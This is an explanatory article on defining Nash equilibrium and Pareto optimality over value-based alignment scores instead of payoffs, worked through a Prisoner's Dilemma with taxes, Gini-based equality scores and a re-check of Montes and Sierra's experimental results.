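# Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality defined over values instead of payoffs in multi-agent systems

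## Games, equilibria and values: the terms needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Two of its concepts are commonly used to judge such situations. A group is at a Nash equilibrium when no member can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In both definitions, "better" means a higher payoff, the number that records how well a participant does.

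A multi-agent system is a group of agents, which can be people or programs, acting in a shared setting. Those who design or study one may care about something other than payoffs, such as equality among the agents or beneficence (the readiness to do others good). Several groups of researchers have proposed different definitions of equilibrium for such cases. Comparing them requires a common example and a few terms.

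### The example game

Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

The numbers are the ones used in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) and *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021). Both papers treat the payoffs as wealth, which builds up if the agents play again.

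A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play one a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Their interest seems to have come from doubting that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

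A strategy is an agent's plan for every occasion on which it has to act. In a single round, the plan is "cooperate" or "defect". In repeated play, it may depend on the past, as in tit-for-tat, where an agent copies the other agent's previous move. In a mixed strategy, an agent chooses among actions or plans with fixed probabilities.

An agent's best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any of its other strategies, given what the other agents do. If B cooperates, A gets 9 by defecting and 6 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore A's best reply in both cases, and the same holds for B.

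Mixing does not help. Let A cooperate with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. A's expected payoff, its average over many plays, is

6*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 9(1 − *p*)*q* + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 3 + 6*q* − 3*p*.

A loses 3 by cooperating, whatever B does, and gains 6 when B cooperates. A therefore does best with *p* = 0 against every *q*.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best reply to the others. In symbols, with *u*ᵢ for agent *i*'s expected payoff, *s*ᵢ\* for its strategy and *s*₋ᵢ\* for the strategies of everyone else, the condition is

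*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) for every agent *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The example game has exactly one, mutual defection.

Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation gives both agents 6 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal here, because the two expected payoffs add up to 6 + 3*p* + 3*q*, which is never more than 12, so an agent that gets more than 6 leaves the other with less than 6. This is not true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. For a symmetric game, the condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the payoff for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. In this game, the payoff for mutual cooperation is 6 and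 the average is 4.5. If a lone defector got 15, two agents who each independently cooperated with probability 3/4 would average 6.375, and mutual cooperation would no longer be Pareto optimal.

The outcomes with a lone defector are also Pareto optimal, since any change from (9, 0) leaves the agent with 9 worse off. Three of the four outcomes in the table are therefore Pareto optimal, and the Nash equilibrium is the only one that is not. Because (9, 0) is Pareto optimal even though one agent gets everything, assessing equality requires another measure.

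### From a value to a number

A value is a standard, such as equality, by which people or programs judge states of the world or actions to be better or worse. Researchers in this area draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values in *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) as beliefs tied to emotion. Values refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as criteria for evaluating actions, policies, people and events. People rank them by importance, and most actions bear on more than one. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle according to which ones conflict. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, lie opposite power and achievement.

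A value is too general a standard to compute with, so Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, have the designer of a system turn each value into a goal specific to the setting. For example, equality may mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores between partners at home. The designer then writes the goal as a grounding function *f*, which gives every state of the system a number from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) to +1 (it strongly promotes it). *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a "value grounding function" and reserves "value system" for an agent's preferences among the values.

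For equality the usual choice is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality in wealth or income. With two agents who hold *x* and *y* it comes to

GI = |*x* − *y*| / 2(*x* + *y*),

which is 0 when they hold the same and ½ when one of them holds everything. Montes and Sierra stretch this range over the scale from −1 to +1 by taking 1 − 4·GI. After one round of the example game, mutual cooperation scores 1, lone defection by either agent scores −1, and mutual defection scores 1. The score depends on shares alone, so two agents with 3 each are as equal as two with 6 each.

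Such formulas reflect the designer's choices. Montes and Sierra use 1 − 2·GI for a simulated society of 200 agents, where the index can come close to 1. Applied to two agents, that formula would give lone defection a score of 0, or "neutral". The ranking of the outcomes stays the same, so the change of scale cannot by itself create or remove an equilibrium for equality. The scale does matter when the equality score is added to the score for another value.

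Agents can also disagree about what a value means, which is a more basic disagreement than one about scale. Sierra and colleagues give four formulas for equality that an agent in this game might adopt. One depends only on the gap between the two holdings, and two others also include the agent's own gain. The fourth rewards the agent's own gain regardless of the gap, so it is hard to recognise as equality.

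All these formulas assume that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes it leads to. This assumption suits equality of wealth naturally but fits honesty less easily, because a state that lists only what each agent owns does not record who lied, and the designer would have to add that information.

### Norms

A norm here is a rule set from outside that limits what agents may do or changes the consequences of their actions. Some of these prescriptions make the forbidden action impossible, while others leave it possible but attach a penalty. Montes and Sierra distinguish prescriptions from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population without any authority behind them.

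Sierra and colleagues apply two taxes to the example game. The graduated tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both leave each agent with 3, and a lone defector keeps 4. Defection is still the best reply, but mutual cooperation is no longer better than mutual defection. The flat tax takes a third of every gain, so all payoffs shrink in proportion and the dilemma remains.

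Neither tax changes the equality score of a single round, since a lone defector still holds everything, but the graduated tax changes it over several rounds. Suppose A defects alone and then both agents cooperate. Without tax they hold 15 and 6, which scores about 0.14. The flat tax gives the same score, but under the graduated tax they hold 7 and 3, which scores 0.2.

Norms differ from strategies in who controls them. In Montes and Sierra's model, the designer sets the norms, and each agent chooses its strategy within them but cannot change them. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction less sharply. Their agents may break a norm if they can justify it, and the organisation may revise norms that clash with its members' values. They use "value-norm equilibrium" for a state of a society in which its norms and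 its members' values agree. This is not a variant of Nash equilibrium, because the definition does not depend on what any agent would gain by changing its strategy.

### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines Nash equilibrium or Pareto optimality over values instead of payoffs has to settle four questions, and most disagreements in this literature stem from one of them.

1. Whose value counts? The score may come from each agent's own value, from one value for everybody, or from some merger of the members' judgments. The Gini formula gives A and B the same number, so the choice makes little difference while both care about equality. It makes a great deal of difference when A wants equality and B wants wealth. Sierra and colleagues point out a further complication for groups with several values: merging the values first and the agents second can give a different result from the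 reverse order, though plain averages avoid this.

2. What does the score apply to: a state, a change or a whole history? Suppose A defects alone in the first round, B defects alone in the second, and both cooperate in the third. Their holdings run from (9, 0) through (9, 9) to (15, 15), with equality scores of −1, 1 and 1. Judged by its final state, this history gets 1. Judged by the average of the states along the way, it gets ⅓. The gap-only formula of Sierra and colleagues scores changes, and if the empty-handed start counts as equal, the fall and the recovery cancel out and the average is 0.

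3. Which deviations are allowed? Nash's test lets one agent change at a time. From (9, 0) that is enough to restore equality, since A can cooperate or B can defect. Getting from (3, 3) to (6, 6) takes both. The definition must also fix the strategies to which an agent may switch. Montes and Sierra found the space of all strategies for the repeated game too vast to search and worked with two small families. In one, both agents cooperate with fixed probabilities. In the other, B does so while A follows tit-for-tat or one of two similar rules. An equilibrium within a small family may disappear when the agents have more options.

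4. How do several values compare? One can merge the scores into a single number, rank the values, or leave the scores side by side. Merging hides a choice of its own. In their tax society Montes and Sierra multiply the scores for equality and fairness (with a correction for the case where both are negative), because they want both values promoted at once. Take one state that scores 1 on equality and 0.2 on fairness, and another that scores 0.5 on each. The product favours the balanced state, by 0.25 to 0.2, while a plain average favours the lopsided one, by 0.6 to 0.5.

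### Five views

On the view closest to the textbooks, Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality need no restating, because payoffs already express whatever an agent cares about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes even feeling guilty among the consequences that a player's payoff function can cover. Montes and Sierra instead replace the payoff with an alignment score, the average of a grounding function over the course of events, and apply the Nash and Pareto conditions to that score. Other authors keep an agent's values separate and look for a Pareto equilibrium, in which no agent, by changing its strategy alone, can improve on one of its values without doing worse on another. Work on agents that learn to behave ethically, including *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), leads to the view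 that agents should pursue private goals only as far as moral values allow. The remaining view changes the test for a stable choice. An agent might ask, for example, whether it would gain if everyone switched as it did. Mutual defection fails that test, because a joint switch to cooperation takes both agents from 3 to 6.

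## The view that payoffs already include values

In standard game theory, a payoff is a number that shows where an outcome stands in an agent's preferences, whatever those preferences are based on. It need not represent money or anything else the agent receives. An agent who values equality has different payoffs from one who wants only wealth, so the two play different games even when the same sums of money are at stake. On this view, a theorist can account for equality by including it in the payoffs and looking for an ordinary Nash equilibrium, without defining a special kind of equilibrium.

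The argument relies on a broad sense of "preference". Hausman (2023) explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that economists use the word to mean a total comparative evaluation, which ranks alternatives in every respect the agent considers relevant. In everyday speech, Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that, because of the promise, she prefers to stay home. Preferences can also be unselfish, as when parents choose shoes for a seven-year-old with the child's feet in mind.

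### What the axioms require

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed under what conditions numbers can represent preferences when results are uncertain. Their theory concerns preferences over lotteries, each of which yields one of several outcomes with given probabilities. There are four main conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
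- Transitivity: an agent who finds *x* at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, finds *x* at least as good as *z*.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, some lottery between *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*.
- Independence: if two lotteries differ in a single prize, the agent prefers the lottery with the better prize.

Hausman lists separately a "reduction postulate", under which the agent cares only about the final probabilities and takes no pleasure in the gambling itself.

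If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, some utility function gives every lottery the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature.

In the example game, suppose A likes defecting alone best and cooperating alone least, and we set the payoffs of these outcomes at 9 and 0. We then ask A what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as certain mutual cooperation. If A answers 2/3, mutual cooperation has a payoff of 6, because 2/3 of 9 is 6. If A answers 1/3 when asked the same question about mutual defection, that outcome has a payoff of 3. A selfish, risk-neutral agent would give these answers. An agent who values equality would give different ones, and might not rank defecting alone first.

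### Binmore's defence

The economist Ken Binmore is one of the firmest defenders of this view. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) quotes him at length and disagrees with him. Binmore separates modelling a game, which means specifying the players' options, information and payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what they will do. He holds that anything that might motivate a player belongs in the model, including the sympathy and commitment that the economist Amartya Sen raised as objections to standard theory. In his view, someone who objects that a player might cooperate out of kindness has changed the game in the middle of the analysis.

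Binmore also holds that payoffs are "revealed preferences". The theorist first asks what A would do if it knew that B had cooperated. If A would defect, the theorist assigns A a higher payoff for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. The theorist then asks the same question for the case in which B has defected. On this account, defection has the higher payoff because A would defect, so it is a mistake to cite the payoff as the reason A defects. It also follows that if an agent cooperates, the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

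In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2009) follows David Hume in limiting reason to the choice of means. Critics complain that the theory becomes a tautology if the theorist may redescribe the consequences until the preferences fit. He replies, "what could be better when one's aim is to find an uncontroversial framework?" He accepts that such a theory cannot model everything. For example, it leaves out people who try to change their basic preferences by forming new habits.

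Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should cover all of a player's motives but denies that choices in a game can define them. A cannot choose between (6, 6) and (3, 3), because B controls part of the result. A must also act without knowing B's choice, so Binmore's two questions replace the game with a pair of one-person decisions. Lehtinen instead treats payoffs as representations of preferences, and defection still follows in a true Prisoner's Dilemma because it is the best reply whatever B does. The case for keeping Nash's definition unchanged therefore does not depend on revealed preference.

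### Altruism and equality in the example game

Let the numbers 6, 0, 9 and 3 stand for wealth, and suppose that A's payoff is its own wealth plus *a* times B's. If B cooperates, A gets 6 + 6*a* by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 9*a* by cooperating and 3 + 3*a* by defecting. Cooperation is a best reply in the first case when

6 + 6*a* ≥ 9, that is, *a* ≥ 1/2,

and in the second when

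9*a* ≥ 3 + 3*a*, that is, *a* ≥ 1/2.

The threshold is the same whatever B does, because cooperating lowers A's payoff by 3 and raises B's by 6. At exactly 1/2, A is indifferent between its actions. If both agents have a weight above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium under the unchanged definition. Under the unchanged definition of Pareto optimality, it is also the only Pareto optimal outcome as long as neither weight exceeds 2. If A's weight is above 2, A's favorite outcome is to cooperate alone, which leaves B with 9, so that outcome is Pareto optimal as well.

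With other payoffs, the weight A needs in order to cooperate can depend on what B does. If a lone defector got 15, A would need a weight of at least 3/2 to cooperate when B cooperated, but only 1/4 when B defected. With a weight of 1, A would therefore do the opposite of B.

The weight A places on B's payoffs has to apply to wealth. If A's four payoffs already covered everything A cares about, adding a share of B's would count A's concern for B twice. The unit of utility is also arbitrary, so doubling all of B's utilities would halve A's threshold weight without changing B's preferences.

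Agents that care about equality play a different game. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for unequal holdings from a player's money. In a simplified version, A's payoff is its own wealth minus *b* times the gap between the two agents' wealth. The table compares A's payoffs under three sets of preferences.

| Outcome | Own wealth only | Own wealth plus B's (*a* = 1) | Own wealth minus half the gap (*b* = 1/2) |
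|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| A defects alone | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A cooperates alone | 0 | 9 | −4.5 |

The altruist in the middle column cooperates whatever B does. The agent in the last column cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. For this agent, cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when *b*, the weight on the gap, is at least 1/3. It is never a best reply to defection, whatever the weight, because cooperating alone gives A a lower payoff and a wider gap than defecting would.

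### Sen's objections

The last column ranks the outcomes as in what Sen calls an assurance game, which he discusses alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (Sen, 1974). Each player ranks mutual cooperation first, then defecting alone, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are Nash equilibria, so each player needs some assurance that the other will cooperate. With the numbers in the table, A does best to cooperate only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is at least 5/6.

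So far, this is just another game with different payoffs, as Binmore would have it. Sen argues that people may act on such a ranking even when it isn't their own. A and B each actually prefer 9 to 6, but if both act as if they had assurance preferences, and trust each other, they get 6 instead of 3. In *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's account of commitment, Peacock calls this acting on an "as-if" ranking. He notes that Sen emphasizes that the players end up better off, judged by their "true" preferences.

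A theorist who assigns only one payoff to each outcome must choose between the ranking A acts on and A's true preferences. If the payoffs follow the ranking A acts on, cooperation is a best reply to cooperation, but the table doesn't show that A is passing up something it wants. If the payoffs follow A's true preferences, the table shows the temptation to defect, but cooperation counts as a mistake.

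Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, generalises the point by contrasting sympathy with commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, cites definitions by Fabienne Peter and Hans Bernhard Schmid in which people act from sympathy when their own welfare depends on how others are doing, and from commitment when they act for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. The weight *a* can represent sympathy, but commitment separates choice from welfare. If A cooperates because it gave its word, although it would be happier with 9, its choice is a poor guide to how well off it is.

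Hausman answers that payoffs do not measure welfare. He quotes passages from the 1970s in which Sen takes preferring *x* to *y* to mean regarding oneself as better off with *x*. He rejects this definition because people can want something most of all without thinking it best for themselves. This answers the objection for Nash equilibrium but leaves a difficulty for Pareto optimality. If people's preferences include commitments, a change that raises everyone's payoff may leave some of them worse off by their own judgment.

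Sen's other proposal is a meta-ranking, a ranking of whole preference rankings. John Harsanyi had already given each person a personal and an ethical ranking, but Sen objected that this offers no basis for choosing when the two conflict. "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments", he writes in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). In the example game, A might have the preferences in the first column of the table, wish it had those in the last, and most admire those in the middle. Sen calls someone who uses a single ranking for every purpose a "rational fool".

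A meta-ranking describes the conflict but does not settle it. Suppose A and B can each choose to act on the assurance ranking. If each can see the other's choice, choosing it is safe, because A can cooperate if B has made the same choice and otherwise defect, which gives A the 3 it would have had anyway. If neither can see the other's choice, an agent who only pretends to have changed gets 9, and the original dilemma returns. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that people reliably show their dispositions, and points to the many newspaper reports of successful deceit.

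Sen (2005) later argued more broadly, in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. An agent who follows a rule because everyone could follow it, as in Kantian reasoning, differs from the standard player in how it chooses as well as what it wants.

### What the reply costs

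A defender of standard theory can still include commitments in the payoffs. Suppose A has promised to cooperate, and breaking the promise would be as bad for A as losing *c* in wealth. Defecting then gives A a payoff of 9 − *c* against a cooperator and 3 − *c* against a defector. Cooperation is a best reply in both cases when *c* is at least 3.

The method is weak because it can fit any behaviour. Binmore grants that, with enough parameters, some utility function will always match what an agent does. His test is whether a function fitted to one set of choices predicts behaviour in a new situation. If A cooperates once, A may give B's wealth a weight of at least 1/2, may dislike inequality and trust B, or may have made a promise. These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. If A learns that B will defect, an altruistic A still cooperates, but an A that dislikes inequality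 defects. If a lone defector's gain rises to 15, an altruist with a weight of 0.6 stops cooperating with a cooperator. These predictions hold only if the theorist keeps the weight fixed from one game to the next.

Binmore thinks attempts to fit such weights to people have failed. Somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In public goods experiments, where each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, two surveys found that 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing. A weight fitted to the first round would wrongly predict lasting generosity. Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have fitted their weights to one bargaining game and predicted play in others, but Binmore cites Shaked's objection that the data only narrowed the weights to a range, from which Fehr and Schmidt chose the values.

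Binmore is a party to this dispute, and his own explanation has a similar weakness. He thinks inexperienced subjects follow a social norm suited to the repeated dealings of everyday life. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as a dislike of inequality. He adds that experimenters cannot use the same choices both to infer payoffs and to test whether people play equilibria, because inferring the payoffs already assumes equilibrium play.

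Redescribing outcomes can also leave the axioms without content. Suppose Jack prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, which violates transitivity. The violation disappears if "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" count as different outcomes. Hausman cites the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Applying this remedy requires a view about which concerns are rational, which the axioms do not provide.

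### Where a choice of definition remains

The view that payoffs already include values is right about the choices of agents whose preferences over lotteries are complete and consistent. If A and B each give the other's wealth a weight above 1/2, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the standard sense, and calling it an equilibrium "with respect to beneficence" only adds a label. But standard theory leaves something undecided in three kinds of case.

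Some agents cannot say whether a gain in one value, such as equality, makes up for a loss in another, such as wealth. Their preferences are incomplete, so no single payoff number can represent them. Other agents can rank the outcomes but refuse to put one value at any risk for the sake of another, which violates continuity. Hausman's example is Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that if the probability of torture is low enough, Arlo would find a gamble between torture and $100 at least as good as a sure $10. Hausman doubts that refusing such a gamble would be irrational.

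The value may also belong to an evaluator, such as the system's designer, rather than to the agents. If A and B care only about wealth, 6, 0, 9 and 3 are their correct payoffs even if the designer cares about equality. Including the designer's concern in those payoffs would lead to wrong predictions of what A and B will do. The designer can still ask whether either agent could make the result more equal by changing its strategy, but the answer depends on the designer's measure of equality, not on the agents' best replies.

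Values that concern procedures or motives are hard to express as payoffs attached to outcomes. If someone is indifferent between (9, 0) and (0, 9), independence requires them to be indifferent between giving A the 9 outright and tossing a fair coin for it, although many people would think the toss fairer. The theorist can treat "9 to A after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, if Broome's test allows it. Motives are harder to include. A may cooperate out of concern for B or out of fear of a penalty, and the result is (6, 6) either way. Binmore's division of the work requires the theorist to settle the payoff before analysing the choice, which is impossible if the value of cooperating depends on why A does it.

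## The view that payoffs should be replaced by alignment scores

Montes and Sierra keep the agents' payoffs unchanged and give each agent an alignment score, which measures how far a course of events serves a chosen value. They then apply the conditions for Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality to that score. The same game therefore has a separate set of equilibria for each value that someone can write as a formula, such as equality or personal gain.

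### Scoring a course of events

The scoring method comes from Sierra and colleagues. They treat the world as states connected by transitions, each the effect of an action. A preference function, Prf, takes two successive states, an agent and a value, and returns a number from −1 to 1. The number is positive if the agent, judging by that value, prefers the new state to the old one, and zero if it is indifferent. In the example game, a state is the pair of holdings, and one round of play is one transition.

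For equality, Montes and Sierra apply their Gini formula, 1 − 4·GI, to the new state only, so this preference function is a grounding function. They explain that because the game starts from perfect equality, tracking the gaps that arise is more useful than comparing each state with the last. Their function for personal gain depends only on what the agent has just received, not on how much it already had. Receiving 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round scores −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, respectively.

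A path is a finite sequence of transitions, such as ten rounds of play. The alignment score is the average preference over all the steps of all the sampled paths:

Algn = (1 / *xl*) · Σ Prf(state before, state after),

where *x* is the number of paths, *l* is the number of steps in each, and the sum runs over every step of every path. Sampling is a matter of convenience. Ten rounds of the example game can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, or slightly more than a million, and the number quadruples with each extra round.

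Sierra and colleagues designed the score to compare norms. They simulated 20,000 ten-round games under no tax, the flat tax and the graduated tax, with agents choosing at random from their available actions. Under the equality formula that depends only on the gap, the graduated tax scored best whenever one of the agents had only one available action. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same definitions, also to compare norms.

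Sierra and colleagues give all transitions the same weight, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With equal weights, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.1 would get the same score as one that cooperates with probability 0.9, because both can produce the same paths. Scoring strategies therefore requires a sample that contains each path as often as the agents' strategies would produce it.

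Because of the averaging, the equality score also depends on when events happen. Suppose A defects alone in the first round and both agents cooperate in the other nine. The gap of 9 between their holdings lasts to the end, and the average equality score is about 0.49. If A defects alone in the last round instead, the gap affects only one state out of ten, and the average is about 0.98. A's total wealth is 63 and B's is 54 in both cases, so the order of events makes no difference to personal gain.

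### The two definitions

An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can raise its own alignment score by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. With *e*ᵢ\* for agent *i*'s strategy and *e*₋ᵢ\* for everyone else's, the condition is

Algnᵢ(*e*ᵢ\*, *e*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Algnᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *e*₋ᵢ\*) for every agent *i* and every alternative *e*ᵢ.

A set of strategies is a Pareto optimal alignment if no other set raises at least one agent's alignment score without lowering another's. Both definitions take the norms as given, so a new tax can change which strategies qualify. Agents may be scored on different values, for example agent A on gain and agent B on equality. Montes and Sierra add that the condition extends to groups of agents and to sets of values, but they do not work out either extension or establish when an alignment equilibrium exists.

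If the game lasts a single round and the rewards themselves serve as preferences, the alignment score is the expected payoff and the condition above is the classical Nash equilibrium. Rewards of up to 9 must first be rescaled to fit between −1 and 1, but rescaling them evenly does not change any agent's best reply.

Montes and Sierra say their concept generalises Nash equilibrium to repeated play and to values other than reward. Nash's definition already covers repeated play if a strategy is a plan for the whole game, and an alignment equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the alignment scores. Someone who thinks payoffs already include values can therefore accept the whole definition and say that Montes and Sierra are analysing a different game. In keeping with this view, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) models alignment among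 several parties with the same inequality, but uses each party's utility instead of an alignment score.

Unlike a payoff, however, an alignment score can be based on a value that the agent does not pursue at all. Montes and Sierra present the model's separation from the agents' goals and decision-making as a merit. In an alignment equilibrium for equality, therefore, neither agent could make the course of events more equal by acting alone, but agents would not necessarily choose their strategies on that basis.

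### The experiment

Montes and Sierra tested the definitions on the example game. For each pair of strategies, they sampled 10,000 paths of ten rounds, starting from holdings of zero. They scored the agents on equality and personal gain.

In the first family of strategies, A cooperates in each round with fixed probability *p* and B with fixed probability *q*. The table gives the reported results.

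| A's value | B's value | Reported alignment equilibria | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Every pair with *p* = *q* | Only *p* = *q* = 0 and *p* = *q* = 1 |
| Gain | Gain | *p* = *q* = 0 | No |
| Gain | Equality | *p* = *q* = 0 | No |

They conclude that valuing equality gives two agents no reason to cooperate more, only a reason to behave alike. If both agents value gain instead, the familiar dilemma returns.

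Agents with different values end up in mutual defection, just as two gain-seekers do. A does best by defecting whatever B does. B wants equal holdings and defects because that is the only way to secure them. If both always cooperated instead, A's gain score would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 and B's equality score would stay at 1, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

In the second family, only B plays with a fixed probability. A tosses a fair coin to decide its first move and then follows tit-for-tat or one of two other rules. Under "mostly cooperate", A cooperates unless both agents defected in the previous round. Under "mostly defect", A defects unless both agents cooperated in the previous round.

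| A's value | B's value | Reported rule for A | Reported behaviour of B | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperates | Yes |
| Gain | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defects | No |
| Gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defects | No |
| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperates | Yes |

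Montes and Sierra conclude from these results that giving A a rule to follow moves the equilibrium for equality towards cooperation, which they call "clearly desirable from a social perspective". They also conclude that the agent with the rule decides the outcome, since the reported equilibria depend on A's value but not on B's.

### Checking the results for gain

The recalculations from here to the end of the discussion of the experiment are this reference's own and apply the definitions above to the reported results.

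The four scores for personal gain are linear in the reward. An agent that receives *r* in a round scores 2*r*/9 − 1, so its alignment score is 2/9 of its average reward, minus 1. A change of strategy raises the alignment score exactly when it raises the average reward, so the alignment equilibria for personal gain are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the repeated game with average reward as the payoff.

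This depends on the even spacing of the rewards. Montes and Sierra assign the scores by rank so that the results depend less on the game's particular numbers. If a lone defector got 15 instead of 9, the scores would stay the same, but they would no longer track wealth. Two agents that took turns defecting would average 7.5 each, more than the 6 from constant cooperation, yet their gain score would be 0, compared with 1/3 for constant cooperation.

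With fixed probabilities, A's expected reward per round is 3 + 6*q* − 3*p*, so its gain score is (4*q* − 2*p* − 1)/3. The score falls as *p* rises, whatever *q* is, which confirms the reported result for two gain-seekers. It also confirms the result for a gain-seeking A and an equality-seeking B, because when A always defects, B scores 1 by always defecting and less than 1 otherwise.

### Checking the results for equality

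In a single round, the holdings are equal if both agents make the same choice, which happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The equality score is then 1, and otherwise it is −1. The expected score is

2[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] − 1 = (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*).

If *q* is below 1/2, the second factor is positive and A does best with *p* = 0. If *q* is above 1/2, A does best with *p* = 1. If *q* is exactly 1/2, A's choice doesn't affect the score. The same goes for B, so a single round has three alignment equilibria: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Choosing the same probability does not guarantee an equilibrium. If B cooperates with probability 0.3, A scores 0.16 by doing the same and 0.4 by never cooperating.

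The equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2) has an expected score of 0, compared with 1 at the other two. It is an equilibrium only because, when one agent picks each action with probability 1/2, the other cannot change how equal the holdings are on average.

Ten rounds are harder to write out, but the reported line of equilibria along *p* = *q* still cannot be exact. Both agents have the same equality score, and over a fixed number of rounds its expected value is a polynomial in *p* and *q*. At any equilibrium on the line strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in *p* or *q* alone cannot raise the score, so its slope is zero in both directions and therefore along the line. The score is 1 at both ends of the line, where the agents never differ, and roughly 0.45 in the middle, where each tosses a coin. Because a polynomial that is not constant has zero slope at only a finite number of points, only a finite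 number of pairs on the line can be equilibria.

The error matters in a game of this length. If B cooperates with probability 0.1, A's expected score over ten rounds is about 0.67 if it matches B and about 0.74 if it never cooperates. When cooperation is rare, most of the inequality comes from rounds in which only one player cooperates, and A can avoid being that player by never cooperating.

The reported line does become correct as the game gets longer. Chance gaps then shrink in relation to total wealth, and the score approaches

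1 − 6|*p* − *q*| / (2 + *p* + *q*),

which is 1 whenever *p* = *q* and lower everywhere else. This limiting score has a sharp ridge along the line, so the argument from flatness no longer applies. Montes and Sierra describe what would happen in an endless game, but their own statement that only the two ends of the line are Pareto optimal fits the ten-round game. If every pair on the line scored 1, every pair would be Pareto optimal too.

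### Checking the conditional strategies

Under "mostly defect", once A has defected, it never cooperates again, because the previous round is never mutual cooperation. Under "mostly cooperate", once A has cooperated, it never defects again. The opening coin toss therefore has lasting effects. The table gives each agent's expected reward per round and the expected equality score when B always makes the same choice.

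| A's rule | B's choice | A's reward | B's reward | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 2.85 | 3.30 | 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 6.15 | 5.70 | 0.74 |
| Mostly cooperate | Always defects | 1.50 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Mostly cooperate | Always cooperates | 6.15 | 5.70 | 0.74 |
| Mostly defect | Always defects | 2.85 | 3.30 | 0.65 |
| Mostly defect | Always cooperates | 7.50 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

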